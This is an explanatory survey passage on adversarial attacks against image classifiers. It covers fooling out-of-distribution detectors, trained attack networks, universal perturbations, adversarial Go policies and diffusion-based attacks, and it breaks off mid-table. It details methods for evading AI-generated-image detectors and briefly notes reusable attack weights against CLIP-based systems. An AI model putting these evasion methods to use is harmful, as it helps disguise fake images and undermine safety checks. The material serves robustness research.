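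Attacks can make a classifier's confidence worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, took pictures that belong to none of the CIFAR-10 categories and used projected gradient descent (PGD), with a budget of 8/255, to make them look familiar. The AUROC of the confidence detector fell to 3.76%, where chance is 50%, so the detector nearly always scored the altered pictures as more familiar than genuine CIFAR-10 images.

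*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found the same reversal for attacked photographs of familiar objects, with a figure of 2% compared with 85% to 89% for two collections of ordinary unfamiliar images. Rejecting inputs with unusually high confidence would catch these attacks but let the ordinary unfamiliar images through.

Stoica and colleagues' own detector scores 25 noisy copies of each picture and uses both the median score and how much the scores vary. Under the same attack, its best version kept an AUROC of 58.81%, a big improvement but still not far above guessing. In another version, raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 improved the AUROC under attack from 18.94% to 54.32% but lowered it on unaltered pictures from 91.15% to 84.72%.

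The test closest to fooling images is by Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. This attack starts from a photograph and changes it more and more while preserving the network's original label. In a small pilot, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 8% of the most heavily altered ones, while the network kept the right label with about 100% confidence. Confidence and energy detectors flagged none of the altered pictures, but a feature-distance detector flagged all of them. When Borji added the feature distance to the quantities the attack minimises, detection fell to zero and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

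Gupta and colleagues did not report how detectors respond to SPOOF's images. A feature-distance detector might well flag a nearly black picture. But an attacker who can query the detector could modify step 4 to keep only changes that also make the picture look more familiar, and Borji's result suggests this could work.

Gursoy and Mansard tested their own detector, which combines three signals, against an attacker who knew how it worked. They set it to reject 5% of ordinary images and allowed changes of 4/255 to photographs of familiar objects. Depending on the network, 86% to 99% of the altered photographs were misclassified without being detected. An attack that ignored the detector succeeded on only 16% to 77%, so testing with such attacks can make a detector look far safer than it is.

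Some protection seems possible for detectors designed with attacks in mind. The detector in *RODEO* (2025) learns a single CIFAR-10 category and has to flag pictures from the others. Its average AUROC was 87.4% on unaltered pictures and 69.3% under AutoAttack, so it still misranked nearly a third of the attacked pairs of pictures.

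## Training a network to produce the attacks

An attack network takes a picture and returns an altered version. Training adjusts its weights until the altered versions fool a particular target classifier. This training may take hours, but it happens only once. The network can then attack each new picture in a single pass, which takes milliseconds, without a separate gradient search.

### The training loop

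Most attack networks learn in the following way:

1. A picture enters the attack network, which outputs an altered picture.
2. The altered picture enters the target classifier, whose weights never change.
3. A loss measures how far the classifier is from the wrong answer the attacker wants, and adds a penalty for visible change.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss through the classifier to the altered picture, and from there into the attack network.
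5. The training procedure adjusts the attack network's weights to lower the loss, then starts again with more pictures.

With *g* for the attack network and *f* for the classifier, training tries to

minimise the average of *F*(*f*(*g*(*x*))) + β · *D*(*g*(*x*), *x*) over the training pictures *x*.

*F* is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer, *D* measures the change to the picture, and β sets how much that change counts. The methods differ mainly in *F* and *D*.

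In step 4, backpropagation first computes the gradient for the altered picture, as in projected gradient descent (PGD). It then computes how each colour value depends on the attack network's weights, and combines the two. PGD would use the gradient to improve the attack on one picture, but step 4 uses it to improve a network that will alter similar pictures in similar ways.

The loop resembles GAN training, except that the frozen classifier cannot adapt, so training is an ordinary minimisation instead of a contest.

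A penalty only discourages large changes, so an attacker who has to respect a pixel budget also needs a hard limit. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers of time series, such as records of power use. It passes each output of the attack network through tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the budget. After training, it replaces tanh with the sign function, so that every value moves by the full budget. The sign function would not work during training because it is flat almost everywhere, which leaves no gradient to follow.

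### Balancing a wrong answer against visible change

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) used this loop against a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained ten attack networks, one for each digit they wanted the classifier to wrongly report.

Baluja and Fischer measure the change, *D*, as the L2 distance between the unaltered and altered pictures. To define *F*, they take the classifier's probabilities for the unaltered picture, set the target's probability to 1.5 times the current maximum, and rescale the list so it adds up to 100%. For example, if the classifier gives a picture 80% for "3", 15% for "8" and 5% for "5", and the target is "7", the desired output is about 55% for "7", 36% for "3", 7% for "8" and 2% for "5". *F* is the L2 distance between this list and the classifier's actual output for the altered picture. The aim is to change the classifier's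 top answer but keep the others in order, which Baluja and Fischer expected to require less distortion than pushing "7" to 100%. The method needs no labels because it uses the classifier's own output on the unaltered picture instead.

With β = 0.010, the three attack network designs got the classifier to identify altered images as the intended digit 62% to 69% of the time. Lowering β to 0.001 raised the rate to 89% to 96%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

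Another of their experiments shows why someone has to look at the pictures. They ran each of the ten attack networks separately on the same 1,000 digits, and all ten succeeded on 283 of them. When they instead applied the networks one after another to the same picture, all ten succeeded on 741. But each network faded the original digit a little further, and by the ninth it was usually unrecognisable. Many of the later "successes" were therefore not classifier errors, because the pictures no longer had a correct answer.

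Baluja and Fischer also attacked Inception ResNet v2, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, with the target labels "binoculars", "soccer ball", "volcano" and "zebra". Attack networks that redrew the whole picture produced the target label for 57% to 92% of 1,000 test pictures. Other networks output only a change to add to the picture. These preserved more of the original but were less reliable, succeeding 43% to 86% of the time for three of the targets and almost never for "volcano". Some changes were plainly visible, such as a few orange specks on a dog's face that made the classifier label the picture "volcano".

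A small L2 distance doesn't guarantee that a picture looks natural. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, therefore added a discriminator, which learns to tell altered pictures from real ones while the attack network learns to fool both it and the target classifier. Their method, AdvGAN, minimises

*L*adv + α · *L*GAN + β · *L*hinge.

*L*adv is low when the classifier gives the target label, and in their experiments it is Carlini and Wagner's margin. *L*GAN is low when the discriminator classifies altered pictures as real. *L*hinge is max(0, ‖change‖ − *c*), which is zero unless the length of the change exceeds the limit *c*, whereas the penalty that Baluja and Fischer used discourages even the smallest change.

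With a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, AdvGAN made one digit classifier give the target label 98.3% of the time. The success rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, and to 86.2% when a plain distance penalty replaced both the discriminator and the hinge. It is odd that an extra demand on the attack network makes it more successful. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more realistic pictures may be more effective attacks, but the comparison covers only one small classifier.

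They also showed 100 altered photographs beside the originals to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for two seconds each. The workers picked the altered photograph as the more realistic one 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The discriminator may have contributed little to this result, because no value in these photographs changed by more than 0.01, or about 2.6 colour levels out of 255, and few people could see such a change in two seconds whatever its pattern.

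In 2018, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues dropped the penalty for the size of the change in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack network outputs a change of any size, and the program scales it down to fit the size limit before adding it to the picture. The loss therefore depends only on the classifier's output. For a targeted attack, it is the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the target label, and for an untargeted attack, it is minus the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the true label.

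With a budget of 10 colour levels out of 255, this attack changed the label of 80.8% of ImageNet test pictures on the classifier VGG-16 and 98.3% on Inception-v3. With a budget of 7 levels, the figures were 66.9% and 85.3%. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 89.1% of the time on average over ten target labels, and the network took 0.28 milliseconds per picture. Adding a discriminator, which had helped Xiao and colleagues, made results worse when Poursaeed and colleagues trained a network to produce a single pattern for all pictures.

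### Training against a copy

These attack networks need the classifier's gradients during training but not afterwards, which Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox" access. For classifiers that return only probabilities, they train a copy of the classifier and attack the copy.

In the simple version, the attacker submits ordinary pictures to the target, trains a copy to give the same outputs, and then trains the attack network against the copy. Against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack succeeded only 10.3% and 13.3% of the time. The copy had learned to match the target on ordinary pictures but had not been trained to match it on altered ones.

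Xiao and colleagues got much better results by alternating two steps. They trained the attack network against the current copy, then submitted the newly altered pictures to the target and trained the copy to match its outputs on those as well. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* reports that the success rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8%, compared with 94.7% and 99.3% with direct access to the gradients.

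On three digit classifiers, the simple version's success rate ranged from 30.7% to 87.3%, and the alternating version's from 90.1% to 94.0%. The 87.3% came from the one target with the same architecture as the copy. A real attacker would rarely know the target's architecture, so the lower figures better indicate how the simple version would do in practice.

### One pattern for most pictures

When Baluja and Fischer trained attack networks to output only a change to each picture, the networks added nearly the same pattern every time. One network, trained to make the classifier label images "soccer ball", added part of a faint soccer ball to the same corner of every photograph.

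A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most pictures. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea and built such patterns without an attack network. For each picture in a collection, their algorithm finds a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it, adds that change to a running total, and scales the total back to fit the budget. With a budget of 10 colour levels, one pattern changed GoogLeNet's label for 78.9% of test pictures.

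An attacker with a universal perturbation doesn't need to see a picture in advance or compute anything when it arrives. Since a single pattern works on four pictures out of five, different pictures must share some of the same weak points in the classifier.

Poursaeed and colleagues trained a network to produce a universal perturbation by always giving it the same random input. On VGG-16, the resulting pattern changed the label of 83.7% of pictures, compared with 78.8% for the older algorithm and 80.8% for their own picture-specific attack network, which had the same budget. A perfectly trained picture-specific network would do at least as well as the universal pattern, because it could output that pattern for every picture. Their picture-specific network must therefore have missed many attacks that were within its budget.

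Tailoring the perturbation to each picture helped far more when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Targeted universal perturbations against Inception-v3 succeeded 52.0% of the time on average, compared with 89.1% for the picture-specific network. The universal patterns contained shapes that resembled the target, such as a soccer ball, so a person can partly see in them what the classifier responds to.

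Repeating the older algorithm, even with the pictures in a different order, gives almost the same pattern. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, in *NAG*, wanted a whole range of patterns for each classifier. Their network takes ten random numbers and outputs a universal perturbation, and different numbers give a different pattern. Its loss is the sum of two terms:

- The fooling term is −log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original label. It is close to zero when the classifier has abandoned that label and grows without limit as *q* approaches 100%.
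- The diversity term compares the classifier's outputs for the same picture with two different patterns added. The further apart the outputs are, the lower the loss.

Without the diversity term, the network could settle on one effective pattern and ignore its random input.

Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven ImageNet classifiers. The patterns these networks produced, limited to 10 colour levels, changed 77.6% to 96.4% of labels on average, depending on the classifier. They changed more labels than the older algorithm on five of the six classifiers for which its results were available. On ResNet-152, the rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 training pictures to 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000.

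The researchers measured variety by counting the labels that the classifier VGG-F gave to attacked pictures. With their patterns, 257 of the 1,000 categories made up 95% of the labels, compared with 173 for the older algorithm. The difference is real, but the diversity term explicitly rewards different outputs, so the count partly measures how well the network met its training objective and does not establish that the patterns exploit 257 different weaknesses.

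### When training repays its cost

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, "real" and "fake". Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, trained an attack network called Tricker to redraw fake images so that a detector labels them real. It has about 8 million parameters, which is small for an image model, and it learned from only 4,000 images per image generator. Its loss is

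α · KL(*q* ‖ *p*) + β · RMSE(*x*, *x*′).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the detector's output *p* is from a desired output *q*. Since *q* puts 100% on "real", the divergence reduces to −log of the probability the detector gives to "real". RMSE, the root mean square error, is the typical difference between the original and redrawn colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

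Awad and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 5. An image that the detector rates 50% likely to be real adds 2 × 0.69, or about 1.4, to the loss. A typical change of 5.7 colour levels out of 255 adds only 5 × 0.022, or about 0.11. With these weights, fooling the detector reduces the loss far more than leaving the image unchanged.

In a test with one detector and one generator, a low weight β gave a success rate of nearly 99% by the third pass through the training images, while higher values left it at about 82%. The low weight did surprisingly little harm to the images, because their quality kept improving after the success rate had levelled off. Changing the generator's architecture affected image quality much more than the success rate.

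The full evaluation covered four detectors and five image generators, or 20 pairs. On average, the detectors caught 90.4% of fakes before any attack and 0.71% after Tricker had redrawn the images. Two per-image attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, reduced detection to 1.56% and 0.35%.

These averages do not compare the attacks at equal levels of change. The per-image attacks could move each colour value by up to 16 levels, while Tricker had a penalty for changing the image but no fixed limit. Tricker and MuMoDIG both had an average error of 5.74 levels, but MuMoDIG's varied widely between detectors. Its error was 1.5 levels against the detector GramNet and 9.9 against RINE, compared with 6.4 and 3.6 for Tricker. Tricker's worst images had occasional ring-like marks and discoloured patches.

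Tricker's main advantage is speed. It redraws an image in about 13 milliseconds, whichever detector it attacks. A per-image attack has to compute gradients through the detector again and again, which is slow if the detector is large. The number of images at which Tricker becomes the faster choice is

training time ÷ (per-image attack's time per image − Tricker's time per image).

For the detector D³, training took an average of 32.8 passes of 292 seconds each, or 9,578 seconds. MIG needs 15.78 seconds per image, so Tricker saves about 15.77 seconds each time and repays its training after 608 images. The same calculation for all four detectors gives:

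| Detector | Training time | MIG, seconds per image | Images to repay training | MuMoDIG, seconds per image | Images to repay training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2 h 40 min | 15.78 | 608 | 5.55 | 1,730 |
| RINE | 2 h 48 min | 7.79 | 1,296 | 2.16 | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3 h 15 min | 8.85 | 1,322 | 2.35 | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 47 min | 0.37 | 7,956 | 0.49 | 5,954 |

A per-image attack is therefore the better choice for disguising a few dozen images. For every detector except D³, training a separate Tricker for each pair took longer than running MuMoDIG, even with the evaluation's 2,000 test images per generator.

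Training an attack network is easier to justify if it works on images from several generators. A Tricker network trained on one generator's images usually also disguised images from the others. However, D³ still detected 43% of BigGAN's fakes when the attack networks had been trained only on other generators.

The break-even counts also assume that the first training run succeeds. An attacker who must try five values of β before finding a good one needs roughly five times as many images to recover the training time. Comparisons that leave out training make attack networks look much better. Xiao and colleagues, for example, list less than 0.01 seconds for AdvGAN to attack 1,000 pictures, against more than three hours for a per-image optimisation.

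### Choosing the target after training

Baluja and Fischer had to train a new attack network for every target label. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained one that accepts a new target each time. The attacker supplies a picture of the target, say a dog, and the network produces noise that makes any other photograph look like that picture to a model such as CLIP. Training works as follows:

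1. CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen, turns a target picture into a vector.
2. The attack network turns this vector into noise.
3. The program adds the noise to an unrelated picture and gives the sum to the encoder.
4. The loss is low if the resulting vector is close to the target picture's vector and far from the vectors of the other altered pictures in the batch.

For a batch of *n* pictures, the loss for target *i* is

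−log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between target picture *i* and the altered picture that carries the noise for target *j*. This is the cross-entropy for a matching task, in which the altered picture meant to imitate target *i* has to be identifiable among all *n*. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches, and Zhang and colleagues lower it as training proceeds.

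Each picture serves as its own target, so the method needs no labels or captions, and Zhang and colleagues could train the network on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million pictures from the web. They then trained the network further on smaller collections, in some versions using additional surrogate models alongside CLIP.

In tests on systems that search for captions matching a picture, the best version of AnyAttack brought up the target picture's caption first 14.8% of the time against another version of CLIP, compared with 6.8% for the best earlier attack. On a task that involves judging whether a sentence fits a picture, it scored 44.8%, compared with 24.8% for the best earlier attack. Without the additional surrogates, AnyAttack scored only 17.5% on this task, so the huge training collection was not enough by itself to beat the best earlier attack there.

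Zhang and colleagues released the weights of their network, AnyAttack, so other attackers do not have to train their own. *VisInject* (2026) describes a system that uses these weights without further training. Attacking each new photograph then takes almost no computation, and the attacker saves time from the first image onwards. *VisInject* also notes that the attacker can choose a picture to imitate, but that AnyAttack has no built-in way to make a system output a particular phrase.

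### A game-playing attacker

The same approach works when the target is a player instead of a classifier. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to beat a frozen version of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's network but not see its weights, so the adversary learned by playing against KataGo, without using its gradients. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search, by getting it to pass and end the game while it was behind. When the researchers prohibited such passes, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the defended program, and it exploited a different weakness, KataGo's failure to recognize when a large ring of its own stones is about to be captured. This adversary won 95.7% of games against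 the defended KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. It won 72% of 50 games against the undefended program with 10 million steps. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. KataGo's developers later included ring positions in its training, and the adversary won none of 50 games against one of the new networks, even when that network used only 32 search steps per move. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings.

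### Where attack networks fall short

The basic loss doesn't reward an attack network for finding a second weakness once it has found one that works. A network that fools a classifier on 9,000 of 10,000 pictures may have exploited the same flaw 9,000 times, so the success rate is a poor measure of how many flaws the classifier has. In the KataGo experiments, for example, the ring weakness appeared only after Wang and colleagues had blocked the passing trick and trained again. Variety also depends on the attack network's design. Baluja and Fischer got much more varied attacks from networks that redrew the whole picture than from networks that only added a change to it.

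An attack network also learns the peculiarities of the model it trained against. One of Baluja and Fischer's networks fooled its target digit classifier 82.5% of the time but fooled four others only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. One of those four had the same architecture as the target and differed only in its random starting weights, yet the attack fooled it only 15.7% of the time. Training against three classifiers at once helped, and the attack then fooled the remaining two 34.7% and 64.1% of the time.

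Tricker's attacks also transfer poorly to detectors it had not trained against, which still caught 68% of fakes on average, compared with 46% for MIG and 51% for MuMoDIG. Transfer between two detectors can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Tricker networks trained against RINE reduced GramNet's detection rate to 6%, while those trained against GramNet left RINE's at 96%.

Retraining the target can also make an attack network obsolete. Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on classifiers that had since undergone adversarial training, without retraining it on the new versions. Most of its attacks failed, with success rates of 6% to 19% on digits and 14% to 29% on CIFAR-10, though it still did better than the gradient attacks tested under the same conditions in 14 of 15 comparisons, the result Xiao and colleagues emphasise. To attack a retrained target properly, an attacker has to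 retrain the attack network first, whereas a per-image attack only needs to be run again.

For any single picture, an unlimited search finds the most damaging change within the budget, so an attack network can at best equal it. Baronov and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the network's shortfall depends on how closely it can approximate the best change for each input and on how far from the optimum its training stopped.

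In practice, though, a good attack network can beat a search that is cut short. On a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened and published, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.9%, while Xiao and colleagues' version of PGD reduced it to 93.7%. Part of this gap probably reflects a weak search, since Mądry and colleagues reduced accuracy more than Xiao's version did when they ran PGD with twenty restarts.

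Tricker's attacks also survived compression and blurring less well than the per-image attacks. After JPEG compression, the detectors caught 32% of Tricker's images, compared with 0.5% of MIG's and 3% of MuMoDIG's. (Compression alone reduced detection of unattacked fakes to 55%, mainly because GramNet almost entirely stopped working.) After blurring, the detectors caught 59% of Tricker's images, 25% of MIG's and 37% of MuMoDIG's. Many websites compress uploaded images, so an attacker may prefer the slower methods even for a large collection.

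To measure robust accuracy, a tester can use an attack network to find the easy failures quickly, but then has to run a per-image search on every picture the classifier still gets right.

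## Searching inside an image generator for pictures the classifier gets wrong

The attacks on photographs described so far change pixels directly, and the changes usually look like static. An attacker can instead search over latent vectors, the lists of numbers that an image generator turns into pictures. If the generator is good, every vector tried produces a plausible picture, and a small change to the vector changes something a person could name, such as the slant of a digit, the shape of a roof, a pose or the lighting. Errors found this way are more useful to an engineer who wants to know what the classifier gets wrong.

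The space to search is also much smaller. A generator of handwritten digits may need only 64 numbers to produce a picture with 784 pixels. Nearly all combinations of 784 pixel values look like noise, but most lists of 64 ordinary random numbers produce something like a digit.

The drawback is that the image is less certain to keep its true label than it is under a limit on pixel changes. A short move in latent space can turn a church into a tower, and no formula gives the distance at which this happens.

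### The first searches, with GANs

Zhao and two colleagues looked for failures near real pictures. Besides a GAN with generator *G*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained an inverter *I*, a network that turns pictures back into latent vectors. For a picture *x* and a classifier *f*, their attack looks for

the *z* closest to *I*(*x*) for which *f*(*G*(*z*)) ≠ *f*(*x*).

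The program draws 5,000 random vectors very close to *I*(*x*), turns them into pictures and gives them to the classifier. If the label never changes, the program widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. A variant that starts with a wide range and narrows it is about four times as fast. Neither version needs gradients, so both work on classifiers built from decision trees.

People can make sense of many of the results. LeNet, an early neural network, classified a "5" as a "3" after the search faded the 5's vertical stroke. A classifier that tells churches from towers changed its label from "church" to "tower" when the search made roofs sharper and buildings narrower. Other changes went too far, turning a tree into a tower in one church picture and a woman into a building in a picture of the Eiffel Tower.

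Zhao and colleagues also proposed the distance between the two latent vectors as a measure of robustness. This distance averaged 1.61 for LeNet, which had a test accuracy of 98.71%, and 1.24 for a set of decision trees with an accuracy of 90.45%. Across 80 digit classifiers, more accurate ones generally had larger distances, so the measure might rank classifiers without labelled pictures.

The search never checks the true label. Once it had turned a "5" into a real "3", even a perfect classifier would change its answer, and the program would report a success. For accurate classifiers, a long distance may therefore mean that the search had to leave the original category. The ranking is still valid, but some of the reported failures are correct answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small moves preserve the label, and that larger ones sometimes don't.

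Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without a starting picture. Their generator takes a latent vector and a category, and it comes with an auxiliary classifier *c* that learned to recognise the same categories. To find a "3" that the target classifier labels "8", the search follows the gradient to minimise

−log *f*(8 | *G*(*z*, 3)) + λ₁ · *D*(*z*, *z*⁰) − λ₂ · log *c*(3 | *G*(*z*, 3)).

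- The first term is low when the target classifier is confident of "8".
- *D* measures how far *z* has moved from a random starting vector *z*⁰. It ignores small moves and averages the excess over all the numbers in the vector. Without this term, the search might arrive at the same picture every time.
- The last term is low when the auxiliary classifier still sees a "3".

The auxiliary classifier stands in for a person but can also be fooled, so Song and colleagues had people label the pictures too. They coined the term "unrestricted adversarial example" for any realistic picture that the target classifier labels differently from people.

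Song and colleagues tested two digit classifiers with certificates. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of up to a given size, here 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, can make the classifier mislabel a particular picture. The proofs covered enough digits that attacks within this limit could succeed at most 35.0% of the time on one classifier and 5.8% on the other. They searched an image generator instead and reported success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%.

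Song and colleagues point out that this doesn't break the certificates, which don't cover newly drawn digits. The percentages also measure different things. They generated 1,000 digits per category, all of which the classifier got wrong, and counted those that people recognised as the intended digit. So 88.8% mostly describes how well the generator kept to its category, not how often the classifier gets new digits wrong. For the digit 1, people agreed with the intended label only 48.3% and 57.3% of the time.

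Targeted searches also succeeded 84% to 91% of the time against three adversarially trained classifiers, on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. Projected gradient descent (PGD), limited to small pixel changes, succeeded 10% to 60% of the time. Training on such changes evidently gave little protection against newly generated images.

Song and colleagues' search starts over for every picture. *AT-GAN* (2019) instead trains the generator itself, adjusting a copy of an ordinary generator until the target classifier mislabels its pictures. A penalty discourages pictures that stray from what the original generator produces from the same latent vector. After training, the generator can turn any random vector into an attack in one pass. In a speed test on digits, this took 0.2 seconds, compared with 2.5 minutes for Song and colleagues' search. Against four digit classifiers hardened with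 PGD, *AT-GAN* reports success rates of 90% to 99.7%, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for the older search.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

GANs were a poor basis for attacks on large, varied photographs. A GAN's generator learns from ordinary random vectors, and its pictures often get worse when a search moves towards unusual vectors. Many later attacks use diffusion models, which build a picture over many steps and so give the attacker many chances to make a small change. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists 18 papers on such attacks against image classifiers.

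During training, a diffusion model sees pictures mixed with noise. At noise level *t*, the mixture is

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · noise,

where *x*₀ is the clean picture and *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises. The network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeats three operations:

1. The network predicts the noise *n* in the current picture.
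2. The program removes all of it at once, which gives a rough estimate of the clean picture: (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *n*) / √*a*ₜ.
3. It mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before, and the result is *x*ₜ₋₁.

Suppose a colour value is 0.7 at a level where the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, and the network predicts noise of 0.5. The clean estimate is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the square roots for the next level are 0.96 and 0.28, the new value is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.62. Real programs take much smaller steps, typically 200 to 1,000 of them, and many add a little fresh random noise at each step.

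To generate a picture of a tiger, the program makes two predictions at every step, one with the label "tiger" and one without. It then exaggerates the difference between them, which pushes the picture towards a tiger.

### Pushing each step towards a wrong label

An attacker can add a second push, taken from the target classifier. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, let the diffusion model take an ordinary step towards the true category, then change the result to

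*x*′ₜ₋₁ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *s* · σₜ² · ∇ log *p*(wrong label | *x*ₜ₋₁).

The last factor is the classifier's gradient for the wrong label, σₜ² is the variance of the noise at that step, and *s* sets the strength of the push.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. An ordinary step draws *x*ₜ₋₁ from a bell curve with centre *m* and variance σₜ². The attacker wants to favour draws that the classifier gives the wrong label, so the bell curve has to be multiplied by the probability of that label. If the logarithm of this probability is roughly a straight line near *m*, with slope *g*, then the logarithm of the product is

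−(*x* − *m*)² / 2σₜ² + *g* · (*x* − *m*), plus a constant.

Completing the square gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on *m* + σₜ²*g*. The correct shift is therefore σₜ² times the gradient, which is the formula with *s* = 1. Dai and colleagues used *s* = 0.7 on ImageNet.

Each denoising step in the diffusion model is similar to the projection in PGD, because it moves the image back towards something plausible. It also undoes part of the attack's change, so the attack has to keep altering the image.

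The classifier learned from clean photographs, so its gradient is of little use while the picture is still mostly noise. Dai and colleagues found that early pushes had little effect. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) attack systems that label distance images from laser scanners. They start pushing only after the overall scene has formed.

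AdvDiff also improves the starting noise. After generating a picture, it computes the classifier's gradient for that picture, adds a multiple of the gradient to the starting noise, and generates the picture again. On ImageNet, it repeats this up to five times.

The attack made ResNet-50 give the wrong label 99.8% of the time and took about nine seconds per picture. Against a version hardened by adversarial training, it succeeded 92.4% of the time. The rate dropped to 41.6% when DiffPure protected the classifier. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to each incoming picture, then removes it with a diffusion model.

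### New pictures or hidden perturbations

The DiffPure result suggests that many of these attacks rely on fine patterns. Adding and removing a little noise can erase such a pattern, but it should rarely change the shape or pose of an object. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) make this criticism directly in *NatADiff*. They generated pictures with and without the classifier's guidance and found that the two barely differed. The quickest way to make an image that fits the diffusion model and fools an ordinary classifier is to draw a normal picture and hide a small perturbation in it, so the search produces the same kind of image as PGD. Dai and colleagues' own example fits this. Their attack on a picture of a mushroom made slight changes, mainly along its outline, which they count as a strength.

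NatADiff aims for more visible failures. Its model is the unaltered photograph that a classifier gets wrong because something else in the scene misleads it. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough. To get such pictures, Collins and colleagues steer the diffusion model towards the overlap of the true and the wrong category. At each step the predicted noise becomes

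*n* + (1 − μ) · ω · *v*(tiger) + μ · ρ · *v*(toilet paper and tiger),

before the classifier's push. Here *n* is the prediction without a prompt, and each *v* is the amount by which a written prompt changes it. ω and ρ set the strength of the two prompts, and μ sets how far the picture moves towards the overlap. At μ = 0 the method reduces to AdvDiff's kind of guidance. Collins and colleagues start at 0.2, and if the classifier still gets the finished picture right, the program can raise both μ and the classifier's push and try again.

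To discourage hidden patterns, the program also averages the classifier's outputs over transformed copies of the picture before computing the gradient, since a fine pattern that works on one copy often fails on another. It puts noise back at some steps and repeats them so that the diffusion model can repair damage to the picture. For untargeted attacks, the program uses CLIP's text encoder to choose the wrong category whose name is closest in meaning to the true one.

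With gradients from ResNet-50, this version fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time. It also fooled eight other classifiers an average of 64.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% for plain guidance.

Some of those errors probably have nothing to do with the attack. When Collins and colleagues used plain guidance with randomly chosen wrong labels, the classifier ResNet-152 mislabelled 32.1% of pictures made to fool ResNet-50, 34.5% of those made to fool Inception-v3 and 33.4% of those made to fool a large transformer. If the attacks were responsible, those on ResNet-50, a closely related network, should have fooled ResNet-152 most often. The nearly equal rates suggest that ResNet-152 would have mislabelled many of the pictures anyway, perhaps because the diffusion model drew them oddly or matched the category's name to the wrong thing. Bouras and colleagues control for this by generating every scene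 twice from the same starting noise, with and without the attack, so any difference must come from the attack itself.

### Keeping closer to a photograph

Two later methods use a real photograph to limit what can change. One is *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025), which pushes each step with the same formula as AdvDiff and also adjusts the starting noise. If the attacker supplies a reference photograph, a saliency map marks the areas that most raise the classifier's score for the true category. After each step, the program adds a matching amount of noise to the photograph and blends it into the image in proportion to the map. The object therefore stays close to the one in the photograph, and most of the changes that fool the classifier have to be made elsewhere in the image. ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 in 97.6% of attempts and the transformer ViT-B in 88.7%.

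Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, skip the denoising steps altogether. They take the encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The encoder compresses a 256 × 256 photograph from 196,608 colour values to 4,096 numbers, and the decoder turns these back into a picture. The attack adjusts the compressed numbers over 150 steps to minimise

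−(average cross-entropy over random resizings and crops) + 10 · (average excess change).

The excess is how far a colour value has moved beyond 16 levels out of 255, so the budget is a penalty, not a strict limit. The program also smooths the change slightly every ten steps.

The decoder tends to turn small changes in the compressed numbers into broad, smooth changes in the picture. Shaar and colleagues argue that these broad changes survive resizing better than static does and affect features that different classifiers share. With gradients from ResNet-50, their attack fooled ViT-B 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best of seven earlier attacks.

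The published success rates come from different tests, but all three groups also tested DiffAttack, an earlier method that alters a photograph's latent representation in a diffusion model. DiffAttack's results therefore give a rough idea of how hard each test was. The figures below are for attacks that used gradients from ResNet-50, and the averages leave out ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | What it optimises | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on other classifiers | DiffAttack's average in the same test |
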